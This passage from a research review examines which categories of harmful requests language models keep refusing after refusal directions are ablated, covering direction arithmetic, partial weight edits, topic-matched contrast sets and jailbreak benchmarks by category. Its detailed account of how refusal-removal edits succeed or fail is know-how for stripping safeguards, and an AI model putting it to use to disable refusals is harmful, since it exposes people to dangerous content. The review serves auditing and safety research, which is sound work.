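A second test corrects for this in most of the models. Joad and colleagues combined the held-out prompts from all 11 groups and kept those that the tested model had refused. They then ablated another safety direction and calculated how many refusals disappeared. The table converts their results into the share of refusals that remained.

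| Model | Safety and content policy | Non-safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 75% |
| Qwen 7B | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 3% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 47% |

The Llama row again uses prompts that a different model, this time Qwen, had refused. Non-safety refusals survived at a higher rate in all four models, and the difference is very large in Gemma. The share that survives is less certain. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the non-safety prompts in the first test and 75% in the second, so the share depends heavily on which safety direction the researchers removed.

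The judge may also count some sensible replies as refusals. Joad and colleagues compared WildGuard with three human annotators on 450 responses to XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them. WildGuard agreed with the annotators on 96.3% of the responses they labeled unanimously, but matched their majority label on only 89.5% of the full set. In the disputed examples, the model asked for clarification, or said that it lacked some ability and then gave partial help. For example, when asked where to take a friend for dinner, it asked what food the friend liked. Such replies are common for incomplete and unsupported requests, so some of the surviving "refusals" in those groups may just be requests for missing information.

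*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) provides further evidence from Gemma 2 9B using a different method, a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites an activation as a small number of active features chosen from a very large set, so researchers can inspect or switch off each one. Before any change, the model refused all the harmful requests and all the self-reference prompts, which ask about the model itself. Switching off 250 features associated with harmful-request refusals lowered the refusal rate to 55% on harmful requests and left it at 100% on self-reference prompts. Switching off 250 features associated with self-reference refusals lowered the rate to 35% on self-reference prompts and 95% on harmful requests. Switching off random features had no effect.

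The fall to 35% partly reflects a change in wording, because the refusal count came from matching short word sequences. In a language-model judge's classification of the self-reference responses, formal refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, while deflections, which avoid the question without formally declining, rose from 35% to 50%. The model disclosed little more than before. The experiment supports the idea that harm refusals and self-reference refusals can change separately, but it removed selected features, so it doesn't show which refusals would remain after ablating a single direction.

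### Malicious code in two Gemma models

A single harm category can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. Young used three direction-based methods to edit an older model, Gemma 2 27B, and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B. Across 972 harmful test prompts, the average refusal rate was 4.7 percentage points higher for the edited versions of the newer model, which looks like evidence that refusals have become harder to remove.

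The whole increase came from Young's own malicious-code prompts. Weighting the opposite results on these and on the public benchmarks by the number of prompts gives the overall figure:

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 = 4.7

About a fifth of the prompts were therefore enough to reverse the sign of the result.

Part of the difference was present before ablation. The unedited newer model's refusal rate was 27.0 percentage points higher than the older one's on the malicious-code prompts and 5.7 points lower on the public prompts. Subtracting these baseline differences leaves an increase of 22.3 points on malicious code and a decrease of 1.1 points on the public sets. The newer Gemma seems to retain its malicious-code refusals better than the older one, even allowing for its higher baseline.

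One of the three edits failed on the newer model, which refused slightly more prompts after the edit than before. Excluding that edit changes the overall difference from 4.7 points more refusal to 1.1 points less.

Young's other four pairs of older and newer models did not show a comparable increase on malicious code. The difference within each pair was between 0.2 and 9.4 points on the same 200 prompts, and many edited models refused none of them. Refusals of malicious code therefore do not generally survive ablation. They could still survive in a particular model, and an auditor whose test set contained few such prompts would miss this.

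### Child abuse, sexual content, self-harm and censored topics

There is much less evidence on some categories that an auditor might care about most. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues suppressed refusal-related features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They report that suppression worked least well in both models on requests about child abuse and adult content. "Child abuse" covers more than sexual abuse, so the result is not specific to child sexual abuse material.

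This result may not apply to ablation. Yeo and colleagues regard ablating the refusal direction as an upper bound on what their feature-based methods can achieve, so ablation might remove refusals that feature suppression leaves in place. They also measured success with the HarmBench classifier, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model refused.

One other result also suggests that adult content stays refused. Kimi K2 still refused all 16 prompts about explicit content after its cybersecurity edit. The two results come from different models and interventions, and neither measures what remains after removing a general safety direction. They make sexual content worth testing further, but they don't establish that it usually stays refused.

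None of the studies discussed here reports separate ablation results for self-harm or for politically censored topics, and results for broader categories cannot substitute for them. For example, Joad and colleagues' crime group draws on 19 of SORRY-Bench's narrower categories but has only 47 test prompts. That is two or three per category on average, which is too few to show whether the model still refuses any particular one.

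Both subjects would also need a judge that detects indirect refusals. A model asked about self-harm may respond with sympathy and a helpline number, and one trained to follow a government's position may recite that position without openly refusing.

### The evidence by category

Each confidence rating below applies to the specific conclusion in the last column and reflects how many models the researchers tested, whether they corrected for the baseline, and how directly they measured ablation.

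| Kind of request | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Largest mean drop across 24 models, 22.3 points (Hadetskyi and colleagues) | Moderate that a cybersecurity direction affects it more than other harm categories |
| Cybercrime, harassment, chemical and biological, illegal activities | Mean drops of 12.3 to 15.5 points in the same study | Low for any ranking among the four |
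| Copyright | Smallest mean drop, 8.2 points, but probably from a lower baseline | Low that it resists ablation |
| Crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics, unqualified advice | At most 11% of prompts still refused in three models after removal of a general safety direction (Joad and colleagues) | Moderate that little refusal remains in these broad groups |
| Malicious code | Large increase in one newer Gemma model, while many other edited models refused no such prompts (Young) | Moderate that strong resistance is specific to certain models |
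| Adult or explicit content | All 16 prompts still refused in Kimi K2; feature suppression less effective in two other models (Yeo and colleagues) | Low that it resists ablation |
| Child abuse | Feature suppression less effective in two models; no direct test of ablation | Low that it resists ablation |
| Self-harm, politically censored topics | No separate result in these studies | No basis for a rating |
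| Incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests | 11% to 49% of prompts still refused in three models; better retention than safety refusals in a second test | High that some refusals remain, low for how many |
| Questions about the model itself | All still refused after removal of harm-related features in one model (*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*) | Low that the same holds for ablation of a direction |

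## Does the removed direction represent the category?

A category may stay refused because the researcher computed the direction from other kinds of requests or removed only part of it. In both cases, the remaining refusals are better evidence about the edit than about the model, so an auditor should rule out these explanations first.

### The pooled direction as a weighted average

Suppose the contrast set has N harmful prompts, of which nₖ come from category k. The category's share is wₖ = nₖ/N. Let mₖ be the average activation on the category's prompts and h the average on the harmless prompts. Because the shares add up to 1, the difference in means is

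r = Σ wₖmₖ − h = Σ wₖ(mₖ − h) = Σ wₖvₖ

where vₖ = mₖ − h is the vector that category k would give on its own. A category with no prompts in the set has a share of zero and contributes nothing. A category with a long vector contributes more than its share of prompts suggests.

A category missing from the contrast set may still be well represented if its vector points the same way as the others. The cosine measures this, and is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose categories A and B have vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.6. If the contrast set contains only A, the pooled direction has a cosine of 0.6 with B. This rises only to 0.66 if B supplies a tenth of the harmful prompts, and to 0.89 if B supplies half. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) avoided this imbalance by spreading the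 prompts for their general harmfulness vector about evenly over 11 categories.

The formula assumes that every category shares one set of harmless prompts. If the harmless prompts also come from several subjects, with shares uₖ and averages hₖ, then

r = Σ wₖ(mₖ − hₖ) + Σ (wₖ − uₖ)hₖ

The second term is the difference in subject matter between the harmful and harmless prompts. It disappears when both sets cover the same subjects in the same proportions. If half the harmful prompts are about computers and none of the harmless ones are, the direction partly tracks whether a request is about computers.

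### What ablation leaves of a category

Let c be the cosine between a category's vector v and the removed direction. Ablation takes away a component of length c|v|, and by Pythagoras's theorem the length of what is left is

|v'| = √(1 − c²) |v|

| Cosine with the removed direction | Share of the vector's length left |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.94 | 34% |
| 0.89 | 45% |
| 0.70 | 71% |
| 0.56 | 83% |
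| 0.30 | 95% |

Even at a cosine of 0.70, ablation shortens the vector by less than a third. In the example with A and B, ablation leaves 80% of the length of B's vector when B is missing from the contrast set, 75% when B makes up a tenth of the harmful prompts, and 45% when it makes up half.

Ablation erases the pooled difference completely, because r has a cosine of 1 with itself. The harmful and harmless prompts in the contrast set then have the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from a model's activations, proves that when two groups have the same average, no linear classifier can tell them apart better than one that always gives the same answer. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) adds that, for two groups, the difference in means is the only single direction whose removal prevents linear classification in this way.

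The guarantee applies to the pool as a whole, not to each category in it. After ablation, the categories' leftover vectors v'ₖ, weighted by their shares wₖ of the harmful prompts, sum to zero (Σ wₖv'ₖ = 0), but individual vectors can be nonzero and cancel out. If category A supplies 90% of the harmful prompts and category B supplies 10%, B's leftover vector is nine times as long as A's and points the opposite way. A probe trained on the whole pool would not detect harmfulness, but one trained only on B and the harmless prompts could still detect it easily.

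*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect with medical images. The researchers used LEACE to erase information about whether a patient had a chest tube from three models' vectors for chest X-rays. Across all patients, detecting the tube from the erased vectors worked less well than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable. The experiment confirms the arithmetic on real data, but it isn't evidence about how language models refuse.

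### Cosines between harm categories

Hadetskyi and colleagues measured how similar the categories' directions are in five of their 24 models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small, Llama-4-Scout and GLM-4.7). They computed a direction for each domain and averaged the cosines between domains over the models and most of the layers. On their own prompts, illegal goods and violence had the highest cosine, 0.94, so ablating one direction would leave 34% of the other's length. Cybersecurity was the most distinct domain, with cosines of 0.56 to 0.70, so ablating its direction would leave 71% to 83% of the length of the others. On the benchmark prompts, cybercrime and copyright were the most distinct.

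These figures fit Kimi K2's results poorly in detail, though they seem to explain why it kept refusing so many other requests after its cybersecurity edit. The expected leftovers differ by at most 12 points, but Kimi K2's remaining refusal rates outside cybersecurity ranged from 44% for privacy violations to 100% for explicit content. Kimi K2 was also not one of the five models. Across the 24 models, refusals fell furthest for misinformation, but they should have fallen furthest for cybercrime if representation in the contrast set decided the outcome.

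The cosines also depend on how the researchers computed them. Hadetskyi and colleagues subtracted the same harmless average from every domain, so any difference from the harmless prompts that all the harmful prompts share appears in every vector and raises the cosines. Sampling error lowers them. Joad and colleagues estimated its size in Gemma 2 9B by computing several directions from separate samples of the same kind of request, and the cosines between these directions averaged 0.97 to 0.99. Removing a direction computed from one sample would therefore still leave roughly 14% to 22% of the vector computed from another sample of the same category. The 34% left for illegal goods and violence is not far above that.

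Much of a category's vector can remain after ablation without causing refusals. In Gemma, the direction from WildGuardMix, a general set of safety prompts, had cosines of 0.65 to 0.73 with the directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. Ablating it should leave 68% to 76% of the length of those vectors. Yet Gemma refused none of the 47 test prompts in these three groups after Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction. The comparison is approximate, since that safety direction may have come from different prompts. Still, it suggests that much of what remains of a category's vector represents subject matter or something else that does not cause refusal.

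The vectors for non-safety requests had cosines of only 0.13 to 0.31 with the WildGuardMix direction, so removing that direction left 95% to 99% of their length. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of those prompts. Low cosines coincided with surviving refusals here, but there is no known cutoff for how much of a vector must remain for a category to stay refused, so a cosine can only suggest which categories to test.

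### Directions from one kind of refusal

Joad and colleagues directly tested transfer between kinds of refusal. They computed a direction from each of their 11 groups, ablated it, and counted how many refusals disappeared in a pool that mixed all 11. The last two rows of the table are for directions computed from other selections of prompts.

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
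|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (WildGuardMix) | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Safety (XSTest) | 91.8% | 39.8% | 1.3% |
| Safety (CoCoNot) | 59.5% | 32.0% | 0.4% |
| Crime | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate topics | 2.2% | 16.0% | 1.3% |
| Unqualified advice | 8.2% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Humanizing | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Indeterminate | 2.6% | 22.3% | 1.3% |
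| Unsupported | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| A separate selection from WildGuardMix | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| All 11 groups equally, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |

Only three of the 33 single-group results exceed 40%, all of them in Qwen. In Gemma, 10 of the 11 directions removed almost nothing. Llama's figures are probably too high, because its pool again consisted of prompts that Qwen had refused.

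The paper's summary table lists a direction built from all 11 groups as removing 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. In the appendix's detailed results, these numbers belong to other directions, so they are not strong evidence that a broad contrast set solves the problem. The Qwen figure comes from the separate selection from WildGuardMix alone, and the Llama and Gemma figures are each the best of five samples from a filtered mixture. Directions that drew equally on all 11 groups removed well under half of the refusals on average, and in Qwen the five samples ranged from 16.8% to 63.8%.

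The table also shows that removing two different WildGuardMix directions had very different effects in Gemma. Removing the first eliminated only 2.5% of safety and content-policy refusals, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that removing a safety direction eliminates nearly all safety refusals. Removing the second, which came from a separate selection of prompts, eliminated 95.7%, and this is the source of the 4% retention reported for Gemma earlier. The findings are compatible if the safety direction in the first ablation test resembled this second direction, which seems likely from its effect. Both directions came from the same dataset, so the categories covered can hardly explain the 93-point gap. Joad and colleagues chose the prompts by different criteria, but it is unclear why that mattered so much.

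Many of the single-group directions failed even on requests of their own kind. For example, the direction from requests for unqualified advice removed none of Gemma's refusals, even though the pool included other requests for such advice. Having the wrong categories in the contrast set cannot explain that failure.

The non-safety requests offer a further test. If their refusals survive because safety prompts do not represent them, a direction computed from non-safety requests should remove more of them. It did not. In all four models that Joad and colleagues tested, the direction from the separate WildGuardMix selection removed more non-safety refusals than any direction from a non-safety group:

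| Model | WildGuardMix selection | Best non-safety group | All 11 groups, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 60.0% | 51.1% | 66.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 75.7% | 6.8% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25.0% | 4.7% | 16.2% |

Adding non-safety requests to the contrast set helped on average only in Qwen 1.8B. The scores combine four non-safety groups, so a direction that removed every refusal in its own group could still score only about 25%. But no direction scored above 7% in Qwen 7B or Gemma, so most refusals remained even when the direction came from their own group. Poor coverage in the contrast set therefore does not fully explain why these two models keep refusing non-safety requests.

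### Harmless prompts matched by topic

The harmless prompts in the contrast set can also produce a poor direction if they differ from the harmful ones in subject matter. Matching them by topic should remove this difference.

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, found that matching harmless prompts to harmful ones by topic made the edit fail. The experiment used Qwen 3.5 2B and 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. For each category, Petrov wrote harmless prompts on the same subject, such as defensive security questions to match the hacking requests. Petrov also drew 400 harmless prompts from Alpaca without regard to topic. The method computes several directions for each layer and edits one layer at a time.

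The original model refused all ten test prompts. With the Alpaca prompts, editing any one of six layers eliminated all refusals. With the matched prompts, the model still refused at least nine at every layer and strength tested. Ten prompts is a small sample, but it is enough to establish a difference this large in one model.

Petrov attributes most of the difference between the two averages to topic. Matching cancels that part and leaves a vector about a tenth as long, which Petrov considers too short for the edit to have a noticeable effect. However, the standard formula first scales r to length 1, so its original length makes no difference. Length matters only if the edit uses the unscaled vector. The amount removed is then proportional to the square of the length, so a vector a tenth as long removes a hundredth as much. The result may therefore come partly from how Petrov implemented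 the edit.

A further measurement fits this reading. Petrov compared the directions with the differences between 18 pairs of prompts on the same topic, one refused and one answered. By this measure, the directions from the Alpaca prompts captured 68.9% of the refusal signal. A processed version of the matched directions captured nearly as much, 60.2%, although removing the matched directions did nothing.

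Matched prompts have worked in other studies. Hadetskyi and colleagues paired requests for attacks with educational or defensive questions on the same technical topics, and the resulting edit removed most of Kimi K2's refusals of their cybersecurity prompts. Park and colleagues matched harmful and harmless prompts in both topic and sentence form. Steering three models with vectors derived from these pairs changed how they judged or answered harmless requests, though the experiment did not test ablation. Petrov's model is also small, and about three quarters of its layers use a nonstandard form of attention. Petrov's result shows that topic matching can fail, but a single model is not enough to estimate how often.

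### Partial removal

An edit may only partly remove even a well-chosen direction. Arditi and colleagues removed it at every layer, but many later studies changed the weights of only some layers, and the unchanged layers can still write along it. In the models that responded most to Hadetskyi and colleagues' edit, two ways of choosing which 30% of the layers to change gave results up to about 70 percentage points apart. A category that stays refused after such an edit might not stay refused after a fuller one. For example, Kimi K2 kept all its refusals of explicit content after the cybersecurity edit, but according to Hadetskyi and colleagues, the publicly available "uncensored" versions of the model refuse no more than 20% in any domain. Those versions may differ in both the direction removed and how fully it was removed, so the comparison does not show which mattered.

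A partial edit can also be enough to remove refusal in one model but not in another. Reblitz-Richardson's single-layer edit was enough in OLMo and Qwen but not in Llama, so Llama's remaining refusals are weak evidence of a second mechanism.

Young notes that the architecture can also undo part of a weight edit in models that normalise a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. Normalisation rescales the vector and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Suppose the edit leaves a block's output, (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the learned factors are 1 and 0.5, the output becomes (0.8, −0.3), leaving aside the overall rescaling. Its dot product with the refusal direction is now 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so part of the removed direction is back in the residual stream. A newer model with this normalisation could therefore seem harder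 to edit even if it represents refusal in the same way as an older one.

Partial removal should weaken the refusal signal in every category. The model can still refuse one category and not others if that category had a larger component along the direction before removal, or if a smaller component is enough to trigger refusal in that category.

### Testing the explanation for one category

The most useful test compares ablating the general direction with ablating one computed from the category's own requests, using new test prompts. The explanation gains support if the model keeps refusing the category after the first ablation but stops after the second. The difference has to be larger than the variation between samples of the same kind, which reached 47 points in Qwen 7B, so the test needs more than one direction of each type.

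If the model still refuses a category's prompts after that category's own direction is ablated, the contrast set is probably not the reason, provided two checks pass. First, activations on those prompts should have almost no component left along the direction, which rules out partial removal. Second, adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, which shows that the estimated direction can cause refusal.

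Gemma's non-safety refusals pass the second check. Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the four non-safety directions at high strength raised Gemma's refusals of 100 harmless prompts from 50 to at least 88. But ablating the same directions removed at most 4.7% of its non-safety refusals.

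## Are some categories refused more strongly from the start?

A model can refuse every request in two categories and still refuse one category by a much wider margin. An edit that weakens every refusal would then stop the narrow refusals first and leave the others in place. Hadetskyi and colleagues similarly speculate that, in their 24 models, refusals in some domains take a smaller modification to remove. This could explain which refusals survive a partial edit, but not which survive complete removal of the direction, and a toy model with invented numbers shows why.

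### A toy model

Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score

score = a + 0.6s − 3

and refuses when the score is above zero. Here a is the request's component along the refusal direction, and s is the strength of a second signal that ablation does not touch. The table gives the scores for three requests.

| Request | a | s | Original score | Score with a halved | Score with a removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
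| A | 8 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.6 | −2.4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |

The model originally refuses all three. When *a* is halved, it answers B but still refuses A and C. When *a* is removed, it refuses only C.

A and B differ only in a, and A's larger value protects it against a partial edit. The model keeps refusing A as long as more than 30% of a remains, but refuses B only if more than 60% remains. Once a is gone, every request's score is 0.6s − 3, whatever a was before, so the model refuses only requests with s above 5. A request with a = 12 and s = 4 would start with a score of 11.4, far above the scores of the other three, and the model would still answer it after complete removal.

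The edit by Hadetskyi and colleagues was partial, so stronger initial refusal could reasonably explain many of the refusals they found. It would be a poor explanation if the model still refused a category after ablation at every layer.

Hadetskyi and colleagues also varied the size of the edit, from 5% to 30% of the layers. In the toy model, reducing *a* further can only remove refusals. Refusals fell steadily in some of the 24 models but went up and down in others, so the toy model is too simple for those.

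### What the toy model assumes

A second signal can keep a refusal going only if it works without the first. In the toy model it does, because the two signals are added. If the model instead multiplied them and refused when a × s was above 3, it would still refuse all three requests at first, but removing a would make every product zero and the model would answer all three.

The toy model also assumes that removing a leaves s unchanged. If later layers compute s partly from a, ablation would lower both, and the model might answer C too.

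Finally, no later layer rebuilds a. If an unedited layer restored half of it, A's score would rise to 1.6 and the model would refuse A again, even though the edit had earlier removed all of a.

The threshold is 3 for every category. A lower threshold for one category would affect its scores in the same way as a larger s, so it would be impossible to tell from refusals alone which of the two was responsible.

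### How often unedited models refuse each category

The refusal rate before the edit can't show which of two categories is refused more strongly if the model refuses every request in both. The model refuses both A and B, so a category of requests like A and a category of requests like B would each have a rate of 100%. Before its edit, Kimi K2 refused every prompt in all six categories of one test set. Afterwards, its refusal rate ranged from 7% to 100% across those categories. The original rates were identical, so they could not have predicted this spread, but differences in margin might still have caused it.

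Rates below the ceiling are more informative. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 12 models and ran four of them both with and without extended reasoning, which produced 16 sets of responses. The table shows how often the models did not deliver what the user asked for. The rates for the top three categories and for specialized advice are the study's pooled figures, and the others are averages across the 16 sets.

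| Category | Prompts | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 12 | 95% |
| Sex-related crimes | 16 | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 15 | 91% |
| Privacy | 10 | 86% |
| Intellectual property | 10 | 84% |
| Code interpreter abuse | 10 | 81% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 10 | 80% |
| Hate | 24 | 78% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 25 | 77% |
| Elections | 10 | 73% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 10 | 71% |
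| Sexual content | 25 | 71% |
| Defamation | 13 | 70% |
| Specialized advice | 10 | 47% |

The models cited inability in fewer than 1% of the refusals, so it hardly affects these figures. But most categories have so few prompts that only large differences are meaningful. Refusal rates also vary by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 17% of the defamation prompts and 92% of the violent-crime prompts, while GPT-5 refused 92% and 100%.

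Child sexual exploitation ranks ninth of 14, which is surprising. The source of the prompts may be part of the reason. Seventeen of its 25 prompts came from logs of real conversations, whereas ten of the 12 prompts about violent crimes came from SORRY-Bench, whose prompts are written to be clearly unsafe.

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) found a different order in 18 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They put harmful instructions into images, 100 for each of 12 categories, and asked the models only to describe the image. Child sexual exploitation and self-harm drew the strongest refusals in nearly all model families. Weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes also raised refusal rates, but by less. GPT-4.1 and Llama, two of the most cautious groups of models, were less cautious about privacy and intellectual property than about other subjects.

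Describing an image is harmless, so DUAL-Bench measures over-refusal, the refusal of requests a model should fulfil. Overall refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 70%, well below 100%, which leaves room for differences between categories to appear. However, a model that often refuses harmless requests involving a subject may not refuse harmful requests about it as often.

In both studies, models firmly refuse requests involving self-harm, violent crimes and sex-related crimes. The findings differ for child sexual exploitation, privacy and intellectual property, so there is no settled ranking of initial refusal strength to compare with the results of ablation.

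Some refusals also come from outside the model. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Opus refused biology questions much more often than other models because separate classifiers screened them. Counting such refusals overstates how strongly the model itself refuses, but leaving them out can understate it, because the screened requests may be the ones the model would have refused most firmly. Li and colleagues left out the 19 of 200 prompts that Gemini's service blocked, so Gemini's rate of 46% for child sexual exploitation covers only the prompts that weren't blocked.

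The available refusal rates do not predict the results of ablation well. Sexual content is near the bottom of the table above, yet Kimi K2 kept all its refusals of explicit content after its edit. Before the edit, the model refused copyright prompts about half as often as misinformation prompts, but it kept a similar share of its refusals in both categories. Copyright should have lost a much larger share if the original rate reflected how hard refusals were to remove.

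The component along the refusal direction is a better measure of strength than the refusal rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a similar component in Gemma 4 31B, along a direction that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful. Harmful requests that Gemma answered were on average 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above harmless ones along this direction, and those it refused were 3.1 to 4.9 above. The refusal direction showed the same pattern. These results support the idea that a larger component goes with firmer refusal, but Karne does not report them by category.

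### Refusals under pressure

Another way to measure initial strength, without editing the model, is to test its refusals with reworded requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. These attempts should fail more often in categories that the model refuses by a wider margin.

Karne tested Gemma on 647 harmful requests, sampling eight responses to each and counting a request as answered if any of the eight complied. Gemma answered 9.3% of the requests as originally worded. When the requests were worded indirectly, the share answered ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other nonviolent crime. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 25% to 51% and 60% to 77%, do not overlap. Hate, misinformation, violence and cybercrime were all between 50% and 57%, too close to rank. The set leaves out the most sensitive requests, so the sexual-content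 figure is weak evidence about child sexual exploitation.

Three jailbreak studies from 2026 also give results by category:

| Study | Highest success or unsafe rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | Intellectual property, 22.7% | Child sexual exploitation, 14.8% |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Crimes and illegal activities | Explicit content |
| *Who Judges the Judges?* | "Other", 23.6%, then sexual and vulgar content, 23.0% | Illegal activities, 18.3% |

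*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is the most useful of the three because it tested the same requests with and without jailbreaks, using eight open-weight models and 24 requests in each of 11 categories. Jailbreaks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. Without jailbreaks, the rate was 1.6% for violent crimes and 20.3% for sexual content, a gap of almost 19 points. Under jailbreaks, the rates for all 11 categories were within 8 points of each other.

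The rate of unsafe answers therefore rose by at least 13 points for violent crimes and by no more than 2.4 points for sexual content. The rate of safe responses fell to at most 87% of its original level for violent crimes, but remained at least 97% of its original level for sexual content. The models were much safer on violent crimes at first, but lost more of that safety. A low rate of unsafe answers under normal conditions evidently does not reliably predict resistance to pressure.

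The comparison is limited because the benchmark scores some categories differently and the averages combine very different models. For most categories, a response counts as unsafe if it either gives usable help or treats the harm as acceptable, but for sexual content and privacy only the first test applies. Under jailbreaks, the rate of unsafe responses rose by about 21 points in the three smaller models, but changed little or fell in several of the five large ones.

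In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, jailbreaks succeeded most often on crimes and illegal activities in all seven models tested and least often on explicit content. The jailbreak success rate on crimes ranged from 0.3% in a Qwen model to 25.9% in the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. Results for narrower categories varied more between models. Misuse of code was the most vulnerable category in Olmo but average in the smaller Apertus model.

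*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which uses Chinese-language questions, found nearly the reverse. Sexual and vulgar content ranked near the top for how often models gave unsafe answers, and illegal activities ranked last. But illegal activities had the highest rate of violations that gave highly actionable help, at 13.3%, so the categories that draw unsafe answers most often can differ from those where the answers would be most useful to someone with a harmful aim. The order of the models also varied by category.

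The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak is another measure of refusal strength. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), this time is rising only for certain models and categories. For biological misuse, it increased 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Developers can evidently strengthen protection for one category much more than for others, although the time also depends on any safeguards outside the model.

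### Comparing the rankings

The jailbreak results match the ranking after ablation only for explicit content, and the evidence for that match is mixed. Explicit content resisted both Kimi K2's edit and the jailbreaks in *How I Aligned Your Model*. Karne's results agree, but those in *Who Judges the Judges?* do not. Copyright lost the fewest refusals in the 24 edited models, whereas intellectual property had the highest unsafe rate in the MLCommons benchmark. Both figures may partly reflect a low refusal rate at the start. Misinformation lost the most refusals after ablation but was close to the average in Karne's study.

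Even a close match would not show that initial strength along the refusal direction was responsible. Suppose a jailbreak lowers every score in the toy model by 5.8. A falls to −0.2, B to −4.2 and C to 0.4, so the model refuses only C, as it does when a is removed. But C is still refused after ablation because of s, and the jailbreak did not act on a in particular.

A mismatch would not rule out the explanation either. Suppose another jailbreak removes s and lowers a by 3. The scores become 2 for A, −2 for B and −1 for C, so the model refuses only A. Complete ablation has the opposite result on the same model and requests. Jailbreaks and ablation can weaken different signals, so a category may stay refused under one and not the other.

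### Severity

Both rankings may also reflect how severe the prompts are rather than what they are about. A benchmark's violence prompts may ask for help with murder, while its copyright prompts ask for song lyrics. If the model refuses severe requests more firmly, violence will seem more resistant even if the subject makes no difference.

Suppose that in every category mild requests have a = 4 and s = 1, and severe ones have a = 8 and s = 6. The model originally refuses both kinds. After complete removal, the severe requests score 0.6 and the mild ones −2.4, so the model refuses only the severe ones. A category with 40 severe prompts and 10 mild ones would keep 80% of its refusals, and a category with the opposite mix would keep 20%. A jailbreak that lowered every score by 3 would produce the same rates. The two rankings would agree perfectly, but only because one category has a larger share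 of severe prompts.

An auditor can reduce this problem by having people rate each prompt's severity without seeing the model's responses, then comparing categories only on prompts with similar ratings. This requires enough prompts at each severity level in every category, so a benchmark with ten prompts per category is too small.

The auditor can test initial strength more directly by measuring each prompt's component along the refusal direction in the original model, then comparing prompts from different categories that have similar components. If initial strength explains the results of a partial edit, these prompts should lose their refusals at similar rates across categories. If the model keeps refusing one category much more often, something else must be supporting those refusals. One possibility is that the model uses information about the category itself. *Refusal-Gated Decoding*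 (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify ten harm categories from the residual stream, but this does not show that the model uses that information to refuse.

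## Do some categories have refusal signals of their own?

A harm category's own signal can explain why a refusal survives ablation only if that signal can trigger refusal without the refusal direction. Suppose a model detects hate speech, fraud and malware separately, but each detection adds to the same refusal direction. Ablating that direction would stop refusals in all three categories. If detecting hate speech also triggered refusal by another route, the model would still refuse hate speech requests.

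### Reading a category from activations

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied its linear ten-category classifier to Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Every training and test prompt was harmful, so the classifier could not separate the categories by detecting harm in general. The paper measures the classifier's performance by AUROC, the probability that a random prompt from a category gets a higher score than a random prompt from outside it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

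A simple classifier can identify the category of a harmful request quite reliably. On 982 test prompts, its average AUROC was 0.937 at the layer the researchers selected, with category scores ranging from 0.889 for harassment to 0.972 for identity-based hate. The average fell to 0.497 when they shuffled the category labels.

Much of this may reflect the subject matter of the prompts rather than refusal. The average was already 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 layers, where the model has done little more than gather information from the prompt's words. The word "pistol" is enough to suggest the weapons category, whether or not the model treats the request as harmful. Refusal wording appears much later. In the 17 refusals that the researchers traced, "sorry" was never the model's top prediction before about four fifths of the way through the layers.

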